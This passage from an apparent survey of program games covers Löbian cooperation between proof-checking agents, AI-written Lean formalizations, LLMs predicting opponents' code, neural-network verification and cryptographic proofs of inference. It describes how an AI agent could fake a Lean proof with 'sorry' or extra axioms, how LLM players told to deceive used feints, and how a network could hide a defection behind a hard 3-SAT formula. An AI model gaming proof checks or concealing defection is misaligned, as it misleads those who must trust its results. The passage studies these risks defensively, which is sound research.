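With three players, the original design can run forever. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for ε = 0.01.

In the improved design, a program draws a random time step T by counting how many numbers in a random sequence come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at every earlier step by giving them the same random sequence with some numbers removed from the front. The simulations cannot go more than T levels deep, so they always finish.

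With three players and T = 10, the design still leads to 4^10 runs, or about a million. But each of the ten earlier steps has only three different simulations, so a program that stores its results needs just 30 runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that storing results makes the expected running time polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the rule for choosing an action is fast. Without storage, the expected time is infinite for small ε.

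The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they share a source of randomness. If they do, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than its floor. This nearly matches what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing texts, without requiring identical source code.

If the programs use private randomness, some of these outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who share 30 gold pieces:

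- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer alone cannot stop a defector.

Each pirate's floor is at most 9, so programs with shared randomness can sustain 10 each. With private randomness, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain 10 each, because such a program can detect a defection only if its own time step is higher than the step at which the defection began.

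1. Let t be the highest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from step t upward. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages at least 10.5. They therefore have to hire lawyers, and both must do so at once.
2. Pirate 1 gains 4 when nobody stops the defection and loses only 1 when the lawyers do. To make defection unprofitable, pirate 2 has to reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
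3. Pirate 2 could then defect from step t + 1 upward. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the highest such step for pirate 1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 2 from the other's, so it meets this condition.

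Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 can then keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, compared with $2 from always returning $4. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 does best by always returning $4. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain when randomness is private remains an open question.

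### Sending the proof with the program

Players in real program tournaments have tried a method that takes even less computation. Filan recalls that many entrants in one tournament searched the opponent's code for text indicating that it would cooperate. In an earlier tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such text and defected anyway. By contrast, a reader can check a proof of cooperation without trusting whoever wrote it.

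George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea to computer security in 1996 as proof-carrying code. An operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The program's author attaches a proof that the program follows the policy. The operating system works out from the code what must be proved, and runs the program only if the attached proof is a valid proof of that statement. If someone changes the program before it arrives, the system rejects it unless the proof still shows that the new version is safe.

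An agent that treated its opponent in the same way would only have to check a proof, which takes far less time than searching for one. Unlike FairBot_k, it could also defect against DefectBot almost at once, because DefectBot would have sent no valid proof.

The budget k then limits only how much the agent will read. Raising the limit from k to k² means checking at most k² symbols instead of searching through every text of that length. But an attachment cannot help if no proof exists within the limit.

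The attachment could also be a record of a program's run, since a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the program does, as Duclaux and colleagues note. Checking such a record line by line takes about as long as running the program, but cryptographic proofs can make the check much shorter.

### Exchanging proofs without going in circles

Suppose each program cooperates only if the other's attachment proves that the other cooperates. Each attachment then has to show that the other is valid. If they were written out literally, each would have to quote the other in full, which is impossible.

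One solution is for FairBot_k to treat the attachment as a hint, checking it first and searching only if it is not a valid proof. A valid attachment saves time but does not change FairBot_k's action, because the search would have found a proof anyway. The Löbian proof can therefore leave out the attachments and describe only what the searches would find. However, FairBot_k must still run the full search when it faces a program without a valid attachment, such as DefectBot.

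The programs can also do without the search if the proof refers to attachments in general instead of quoting a particular one. Let both programs read both attachments. Each cooperates exactly when one of the attachments is a proof, of at most k symbols, of this sentence:

"For every possible pair of attachments, these two programs either both cooperate or both defect."

The sentence is easy to prove, because both programs apply the same test to the same texts. The proof needs O(lg k) symbols, does not quote any attachment, and does not use Löb's theorem. If either player attaches the proof, both programs cooperate.

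A program that follows this rule is unexploitable, because it cooperates only after checking a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. It also defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even when the attachments are blank, so the sentence is false and has no proof.

The rule also makes it easy to prove that a program defects. A program that only reads attachments defects against DefectBot because DefectBot's blank attachment is not a proof, whereas FairBot_k defects only after its proof search fails. It takes a few lines to show that a blank attachment is not a proof, so the program would pass PrudentBot's DefectBot test without any proof of finite consistency.

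The two programs can differ in other ways, but their tests must match exactly. Suppose one accepts proofs of up to a million symbols and the other accepts up to two million. Anyone could pad a short proof to 1.5 million symbols, and only one of the programs would accept it. The programs would then act differently, which would make the sentence false. Since a sound system cannot prove a false sentence, no acceptable proof exists, and both programs always defect.

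Payor's post similarly separates the decision from the agents. In one of its designs for groups, the members agree on a shared process that activates only if it verifies that doing so would make everyone cooperate. The members then only have to verify that process. Payor warns that a central process like this can be manipulated if its checks are unreliable.

### Who pays for the proof

With attachments, the proof still has to be found by the program's author, who can work on it before the match and probably knows why the program cooperates. However, players in a program game submit their code at the same time, so an author cannot write a proof about an opponent's unknown code. The author could instead supply a template with gaps for the opponent's code and budget. If both programs follow a standard rule like the one above, filling in the gaps takes very little work. Otherwise, the players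 need time between seeing each other's code and running the match.

If a program cooperates for a complicated reason, such as that a large random 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, its author may be unable to prove that it cooperates. The reader will then treat the program like a defector.

Attaching a proof helps only with claims the sender wants the reader to believe. A player who plans to exploit CUPOD_k has no reason to send the proof of defection that CUPOD_k looks for, so CUPOD_k would still have to find it itself.

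## How well do current AI provers handle these proofs?

Programmers who have to supply a proof with their program can now have a language model write much of the proof. Language models have already proved many theorems about how open-source agents treat each other. But FairBot_k can't use these theorems while it runs, because it needs a proof in its own proof system that is short enough for its budget. In September 2026, Levine still listed a first real proof search between two bounded agents as an open problem.

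### Re-proving known outcomes

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML that Levine credits to Duclaux and colleagues, describes the most direct test so far. The team wrote nine programs in Lean and proved by hand a theorem stating the outcome of each of the 45 possible pairings, including each program with a copy of itself. They then built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into an outcome theorem with a Lean-checked proof. Without human help, the system re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems.

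The paper's abstract doesn't identify the five failures or give the cost of the runs. Which five failed matters because some pairings are far harder than others. A proof about CooperateBot against DefectBot only has to follow two one-line programs, while a proof about FairBot_k against its copy has to use the bounded Löb theorem. In the team's later library of twelve programs, six never search for proofs, so 21 of the 78 pairings can be settled by running short programs. A prover could therefore have a success rate of 89% and still fail on exactly the pairings that need Löb's theorem.

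Levine describes the same problem using an imaginary tool for proving inequalities. The tool has a high pass rate because its benchmark is full of short problems that follow a template, but the mathematician using it needs a proof of one difficult lemma.

The 45 theorems were also easier targets than open questions, because the team already knew they were all true and had built a library of verified results for the system to use.

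### Writing 159,000 lines of Lean

For their November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues used AI agents on results that nobody had formalized before. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models then wrote most of the code. The work took about two months and produced about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The table shows the steps in order. (The days add up to 24, although the team changed the code on only 23 days, because some steps overlapped.)

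| Step | Days with changes to the code | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The system S, and the bounded Löb theorem with one part still assumed | 4 | 23,000 |
| The missing part, bounded inner necessitation | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with only partial information about each other | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

The proof of bounded inner necessitation grew by an average of about 19,000 lines per day of work. Just reading the whole formalization at two seconds per line would take about 88 hours.

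Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody has to read all of the code. An AI agent could still cheat by leaving a gap marked with the keyword "sorry", which Lean allows, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. The finished code contains no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The kernel also can't check whether a theorem means what its authors intended. Levine's imaginary tool, likewise, can return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. To guard against this, Duclaux and colleagues put the outcome theorems into a fixed template. It names the two programs and their actions, and specifies whether the result holds at every budget or only at every sufficiently large one. An automatic check confirms that each pairing in the experiments has either a theorem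 or a label marking it as open.

People who want to trust the results still have to read ten definitions, including those of proof length and □_k. They also have to trust Foundation, a Lean library of mathematical logic that the project builds on.

The closest earlier work is Berns's ModalAgents, part of a Lean library called Formalized Agent Foundations. Duclaux and colleagues note that it has neither proof lengths nor an evaluator, the component that determines what a program plays. Its theorems therefore cover FairBot but not FairBot_k.

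AI provers also work on this scale in other areas of mathematics. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes thousands of language-model agents that translated 26 textbooks, on subjects from analysis to probability, into about 500,000 lines of Lean containing more than 45,000 definitions and theorems. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* presents a system that solved 30 problems in an ICML challenge on theoretical computer science. Its six AI agents split a theorem into smaller ones, look for counterexamples, prove the pieces separately and build whatever the existing library lacks. So current provers can produce long formal proofs about programs, but these projects did not require them to keep a proof within a fixed number of symbols.

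### The proof that FairBot_k needs

The Lean theorem that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate is about S but is proved outside it. FairBot_k cooperates only if its search finds a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that such a proof exists when k is large enough, but they did not write it down.

FairBot_k's match against CooperateBot is the simplest example. The outcome depends on a single proof in S, of some fixed length N, that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k for every k. That statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms of S, including the non-standard models, so by Gödel's completeness theorem, S can prove it.

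The completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't give the proof itself or the value of N. Duclaux and colleagues use the same theorem to show that S can prove the premise of the bounded Löb theorem when FairBot_k meets its copy. The cooperation threshold depends on the length of that proof, so the threshold is also unknown.

The proof of the bounded Löb theorem describes how to build the missing text, so an AI prover wouldn't have to search for it blindly. The text may be too long to write, however. If verifying a proof inside S takes as much work as the degree-16 bound allows, the text could be far too long for any prover. If the work is closer to Critch's linear estimate, the text might fit on an ordinary computer. Trying to build it with an AI prover could be a good way to find out.

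Some theorems about the agents can't be proved in S. For example, Lean has checked that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot at every budget. The proof relies on the soundness of S. S can prove this outcome for each particular k, but not for all k at once. If S were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so at some large budget FairBot_k would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling this out for every k would amount to proving that S is consistent, which S can't do. Lean can prove it because Lean's logic is much stronger than PA.

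### Acting on a theorem instead of searching

If a theorem already settles how FairBot_k's search will end, running the search seems unnecessary. The software that runs FairBot_k could skip the search and use the known result, as compilers do with some calculations. FairBot_k's source code would stay the same, so everything that opponents can prove about it would still hold. Rewriting FairBot_k itself would create a new program, which the existing theorems don't cover.

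The shortcut already works for some matches that end in defection. FairBot_k defects against both DefectBot and CUPOD_k at every budget, so the software could return D immediately without checking every text of up to k symbols.

Returning C without running the proof search doesn't yet work for cooperation. FairBot_k can't cooperate with anyone at a very small budget, because even the sentence it has to prove wouldn't fit. Every theorem in which it cooperates therefore applies only above some threshold, and nobody has calculated the thresholds. If k is a billion, for example, we can't tell from the theorem about two copies whether that is enough. If it isn't and the software returns C anyway, an opponent that ran its own search would find no proof and defect, so the player who took the shortcut would get 0 instead of 1. The explicit threshold that Levine asks for would remove this risk.

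Researchers could also write new agents that use Lean as their proof system. These agents could follow the rule from the previous section, under which both programs cooperate if one of their attachments proves that they always act alike. That proof is short, and it wouldn't need to describe how Lean's checker works. Current AI provers could almost certainly write it, and the agents wouldn't have to search for a proof during the match.

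Lean would also help PrudentBot_k, which may not be able to prove within its budget that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. An agent that accepted Lean proofs could use the existing theorem that FairBot_k does so at every budget. This is the same remedy as running the test in a stronger system, and it has the same problem if the opponent's search uses Lean's logic.

### What such an agent would have to trust

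FairBot_k cannot be exploited if S is sound, and S is little more than PA. An agent that acts on Lean proofs must trust a much stronger logic, as well as the kernel that implements it. If the kernel had a bug, an opponent might be able to attach a false proof of cooperation and then defect. The agent could reduce this risk by also running a second, independently written checker, which Lean's design allows.

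The agent also has to trust that the Lean version of its opponent matches the real program. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' library are written in a small language with ten basic constructions. An opponent written in Python would need a translation, and the kernel would check only theorems about the translation. If the translation left out a line that makes the program defect, Lean could accept a valid proof that the opponent cooperates.

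Lean can at least make such assumptions explicit. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras considers AI agents that can't read each other's code and so need another way to make their promises credible. Each agent declares whether it will cooperate or defect, and a shared wrapper makes that declaration binding. The agents play the Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation but defection is safer if the other player might defect. Ondras proved in Lean that when every agent uses the wrapper, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection.

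The theorem assumes that the outside source reporting the declarations is truthful, and anyone who applies it has to prove this in Lean for their own source. The paper includes one source that meets the requirement and one that doesn't. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* isolates the same assumption and adds an automatic check on 56 definitions and theorems. If any of them starts to depend on a new axiom, the code no longer compiles. Checks like these can show that a proof depends on a truthful source, but establishing that a real source is truthful requires evidence from outside Lean.

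### Language models that read code without proofs

Players could also skip proofs and ask a language model to read the opponent's program and predict what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 Python strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same players meet for several rounds. The model had to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the right answer.

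A model might recognize a well-known strategy by its name instead of working out what the code does. So the researchers also tested a masked version, without comments or informative class names, and an obfuscated version, in which random strings replaced all the names. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
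| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Removing the names made little difference to the best models, so they were not relying mainly on recognition. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, especially for the weaker models. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. Since this is a yes-or-no question, always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%, and possibly much more. These models are all at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

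The task is much simpler than FairBot_k's. The opponent in the test always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is trying to predict the model. Running the strategy for ten rounds would also answer the question in a fraction of a second.

Even a model that sometimes predicts wrongly can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent uses a model to predict whether another program will cooperate, then does the same as the prediction, and the model is right 88% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With the one-shot payoffs used so far, a program that cooperates with this agent gets 0.88 × 2, or 1.76 on average. A program that defects gets 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3, or 1.24. Cooperating gives the higher average payoff as long as the model is right more than 75% of the time.

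However, this calculation assumes that an opponent can't predict when the model will make a mistake. An opponent who finds one defecting program that the model consistently misreads can submit it in every match and get 3 each time. The agent could avoid this by asking the model for a Lean proof instead of a prediction. If the model misread the code, it would fail to produce a valid proof, and the agent would defect. The agent might then miss some chances to cooperate, but an opponent couldn't exploit it just by misleading the model.

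### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play against each other by writing programs. Each match had ten programming rounds. In each round, two players, both using the model Kimi K2, described their strategies in words and then wrote Python programs. From the second round onward, each player could first study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's current code as input and could analyze it before choosing a move.

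The researchers used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. Players gain a point for taking a coin of their own color and lose two points when the opponent takes one. The Coin Game has fewer famous strategies for a model to remember from its training data. For each game, the researchers gave the players one of three goals:

- maximize their own payoff;
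- maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- maximize it, using deception where it helps.

Each pairing of goals had ten independent runs. Players with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Players with the cooperative goal mostly added defenses against exploitation and were the most likely to imitate their opponents directly.

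These matches did not require proofs. A player could study the opponent's old program at length, but its own program had to deal with new code during the match, using whatever analysis the player had written in advance. Such a program is closer to the tournament programs that searched their opponents' code for signs of cooperation than to FairBot_k. The deceptive players' poor results are encouraging, but both sides used the same model. A stronger model might be able to write deceptive code that a weaker one can't recognize.

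In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models as "approximate interpreters" of other players' code. A language model writes a program to play against an opponent's fixed program, then repeatedly revises its own program using the payoffs from play and automatic tests that check whether the code runs properly. Lin and colleagues report that this method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative task in which players gather food on a grid.

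They give Rice's theorem as one reason for not requiring formal verification, but the theorem doesn't stop anyone from writing code that is easy to verify. The players in these experiments also had little reason to mislead each other, since coordination games reward compatible choices. Good results in these games are therefore weak evidence that approximate reading would be safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by appearing to cooperate and then defecting.

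## Can the method reach agents that are neural networks?

The agents discussed so far have a few lines of readable code. A language model consists of a short program and a file of weights, which are billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, so no programmer wrote a line that determines when the model cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that a language model can read a Python strategy and usually predict its moves. But nobody can predict what a large network will do by reading its weights.

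The logic still applies in principle. A file of weights is a finite text and running a network is an ordinary computation, so arithmetic can express the sentence "this network outputs C when it reads this text". The hard parts are choosing the right sentence and finding a short enough proof of it.

### What the proof would have to establish

A sentence about a network's output makes sense only if the network has a definite output. Language models usually run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the server handles together, and that changing one token changes every token after it.

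Solberg therefore converts models to integer arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. The converted model is a new program, so proofs about it don't carry over to the original. On Wikipedia text, the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a model picks tokens at random, the sentence also has to specify the random seed.

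For one fixed input, the record of the run is already a proof. In Solberg's system, the record for 4,096 tokens contains about 117 billion numbers, including the weights, or roughly 470 gigabytes. FairBot_k would need a budget at least that large to accept such a proof.

Often a single run isn't enough. Suppose the network reads a 100-token message before it acts. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^518 possible messages. Nobody can record all those runs, so a proof that the network always cooperates has to use a general argument.

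The Löbian argument also needs a general claim about the network. The proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate starts from the fact that FairBot_k cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists, which is clear from its code. For a network that has learned the same rule, someone would have to show that it cooperates in every such case, and no line of code establishes this.

A programmer could avoid part of the problem by putting the network inside an ordinary program. The network would suggest proofs, and the program would cooperate only if a conventional checker accepted one. This program is unexploitable however badly the network reasons. But the Löbian argument works only if the program cooperates whenever a short proof exists, and the network might overlook one. The earlier rule in which both programs check attached proofs avoids this failure because the programs' actions depend only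 on the attached texts.

### Why simple properties are hard to verify

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Many of the networks they study use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input in a region leads one of these networks to a forbidden output is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities define both the region and the forbidden outputs. Such an input is easy to check once found, but unless NP = coNP, there are cases where no such input exists and no proof of polynomial length can show this.

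One can show that the problem is NP-hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and inputs between 0 and 1.

- For each variable x, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- For each clause, such as "x or y or not z", it computes ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)). If the variables are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.

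Some input makes all these values zero if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 neurons.

An opponent could use this to hide a defection. The opponent picks a secret setting of the variables and builds a random formula that it satisfies. The network cooperates unless its input contains a setting that satisfies the formula. Nobody can prove that this network always cooperates, because it doesn't, and finding the exception requires solving the formula, which can be very hard if the opponent chooses it well. A limit on running time would have excluded the program in the earlier trick with random formulas, which had to try every setting before it acted, but it would not exclude this network, which responds almost at once.

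### What current verifiers can handle

The field holds a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. The table describes some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Property | Problems |
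|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid in every state | 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences get the same label | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets ten requirements over ranges of flight conditions | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 200 |
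| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing between one pixel and all of them doesn't change the label | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved that the property holds in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The best tools start from the range of each input, compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and check whether the output ranges rule out a violation. These ranges can be too wide because the calculation does not fully account for how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. When the ranges are too wide to rule out a violation, a tool splits the problem into cases, such as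 a certain neuron being on or off, and computes the ranges again for each case. The aircraft networks have 300 neurons, so there are up to 2^300 combinations of cases, and a tool succeeds only if good bounds let it skip nearly all of them.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. In those problems, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network receives only those numbers. The tool proves that every point in a box around some known rewordings gets the right label, but a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which does most of the processing.

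In general, the properties that cover the whole range of inputs are for networks with only a handful of inputs, while the properties for large networks cover only small changes to one image. An agent that wanted to prove "this language model cooperates with me" would have to prove a broad property of a very large network. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has about 400 billion weights, some 2,900 times as many as VGGNet-16.

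Training can make a network easier to verify, but the network then performs worse. One of the competition's problem sets uses image classifiers that researchers trained for this purpose. On small photographs from ten categories, one classifier labels 83.5% correctly, and for 66.0% the winning tool can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct label. A wider version labels 85.4% correctly, but the provable share drops to 60.3%, and about 14% of the proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Levine's trading bot involved the same conflict between performance and verifiability.

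The tools would also need to produce proofs that others can check. Tools don't currently have to supply a proof when they report that a property holds, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. They recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new standard format does help with agents, because it can express properties that link several networks, such as a claim about two players.

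### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single attention layer and no other layers of computation, and its task was to find the largest of K numbers.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs. Suppose researchers have found that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies whatever number it attends to. A proof could compare the network's attention across the 4,096 pairs of numbers, check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and combine the results. This replaces millions of runs with a few thousand smaller checks.

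The experiments gave preliminary evidence that understanding does shorten proofs. However, the researchers could not shorten the part about copying by much.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee is better the less computation it takes and the closer it comes to the true accuracy. A program that always returned 0% would be fast but useless, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a fast program whose guarantee is reasonably close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy will be far too low.

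The main obstacle is what the 2024 paper calls "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, so it leaves small remainders with no pattern. A proof has to assume that they all push the output in the worst direction. If 100 remainders of size 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances can grow until the guarantee is worthless. The paper suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would be weaker protection against an opponent that can pick its network.

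Even a tight guarantee of this kind concerns average accuracy over a distribution of inputs, whereas FairBot_k needs a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The guarantee would suit the variant in which each agent looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. But a guarantee that a network cooperates on 99% of inputs helps only if the opponent can't steer the match toward the other 1%.

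### Is the program shown the program that runs?

A player could also publish one network and run another. Program games assume that the published program is the one that runs. Users of hosted language models already face this problem because they see only the text they get back. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a different model to save money.

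Cryptographic proofs of inference let a provider show which neural network produced an output. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. With each response, it can then prove that the committed network produced that output from a given input. In Solberg's system, the statement being proved also fixes the random seed, which the provider doesn't choose, so the provider can't keep rerunning the network until it gets an answer it likes.

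Instead of writing a formal proof from axioms, the provider encodes the record of the run as a huge table of numbers that must satisfy fixed equations, and the checker tests random combinations of those equations. A false claim could pass by luck, but Solberg puts the chance at about 2^−103.

The computing time required has fallen quickly. According to *DiFR* (2025), one earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Another, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-weight version. Solberg's Sable needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The table compares Sable with two other systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and the separate project that Song (2026) describes in *FlashProve-Next*.

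| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 400 billion weights per token | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second | One proof in 450 seconds |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB | 8 MiB |
| Arithmetic | Converted to integers | Converted to integers | The model's own |
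| Keeps weights secret | No | Yes | Intended, but not fully proved |

The speeds aren't directly comparable. A FlashProve proof covers only one generated token by default, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Song's system takes much longer relative to the size of its model, but doesn't require the provider to change how the model runs.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

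Some checks take much less compute but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the network's internal values and reveals a small sample of them. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same kind of model. But the method assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values, and a dishonest provider would look for a network that violates this assumption.

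In a program game, the weights are public, so an agent with a suitable graphics processor can do an even simpler check by rerunning the integer version of the network and comparing the outputs. For Solberg's 4,096-token example, this takes about 1.9 seconds, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. The proof is more useful to an agent that lacks the hardware or the weights.

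All these methods establish which computation ran, but not whether its reasoning was sound. If a network outputs "My opponent has proved that it will cooperate, so I will too" when the opponent has proved nothing, the proof of inference is still valid, because it shows only that the network produced that output.

Proofs of inference also can't replace the Löbian argument, because each proof covers a finished run on one input. If two networks each wait to read the other's proof before choosing an action, neither can start. A referee could ensure that players run the programs they publish by requiring a proof of inference with every action, but the players would still have to work out in advance what those programs will do.

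### Cooperating on partial information

An agent that can't prove how a network will act may still know something about it, such as which family of models it belongs to or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cover this case by giving each program a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code.

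To act on this belief, an agent works out what it would do against each program on the list. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. For example, suppose FairBot_k believes its opponent is a copy of itself with probability 0.6 and DefectBot with probability 0.4. It would cooperate only with the copy, so the total is 0.6. It cooperates if its caution is 0.5 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

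The experiments used the eight programs in the table. The last column assumes, as in the main experiments, that certificates of failed searches don't fit within the budget.

| Program | Cooperates if | FairBot_k's action toward it |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | C |
| DefectBot | never | D |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | C |
| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot | D |
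| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated copy of itself | D |
| FairBot_k | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | C |
| CUPOD_k | it finds no proof that the opponent defects | D |

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0, the signal has nothing to do with the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Duclaux and colleagues blurred the signal in two ways, so that similar programs were harder to tell apart:

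- **Behavioral signals** treat two programs as similar if they take the same action against most opponents.
- **Syntactic signals** treat them as similar if it takes few edits to turn one program's code into the other's.

FairBot_k and CUPOD_k are close on both measures. Their code is identical except that C and D are swapped, and they act differently against only two of the eight opponents, DBot and EBot.

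When players choose among these programs with full transparency, there are some equilibria in which both always cooperate, some in which both always defect, and one in which they choose programs at random and both cooperate 11 times out of 18. FairBot_k is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with probability at least 1/9 in each.

When Duclaux and colleagues lowered the transparency, full cooperation disappeared abruptly. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below that threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling.

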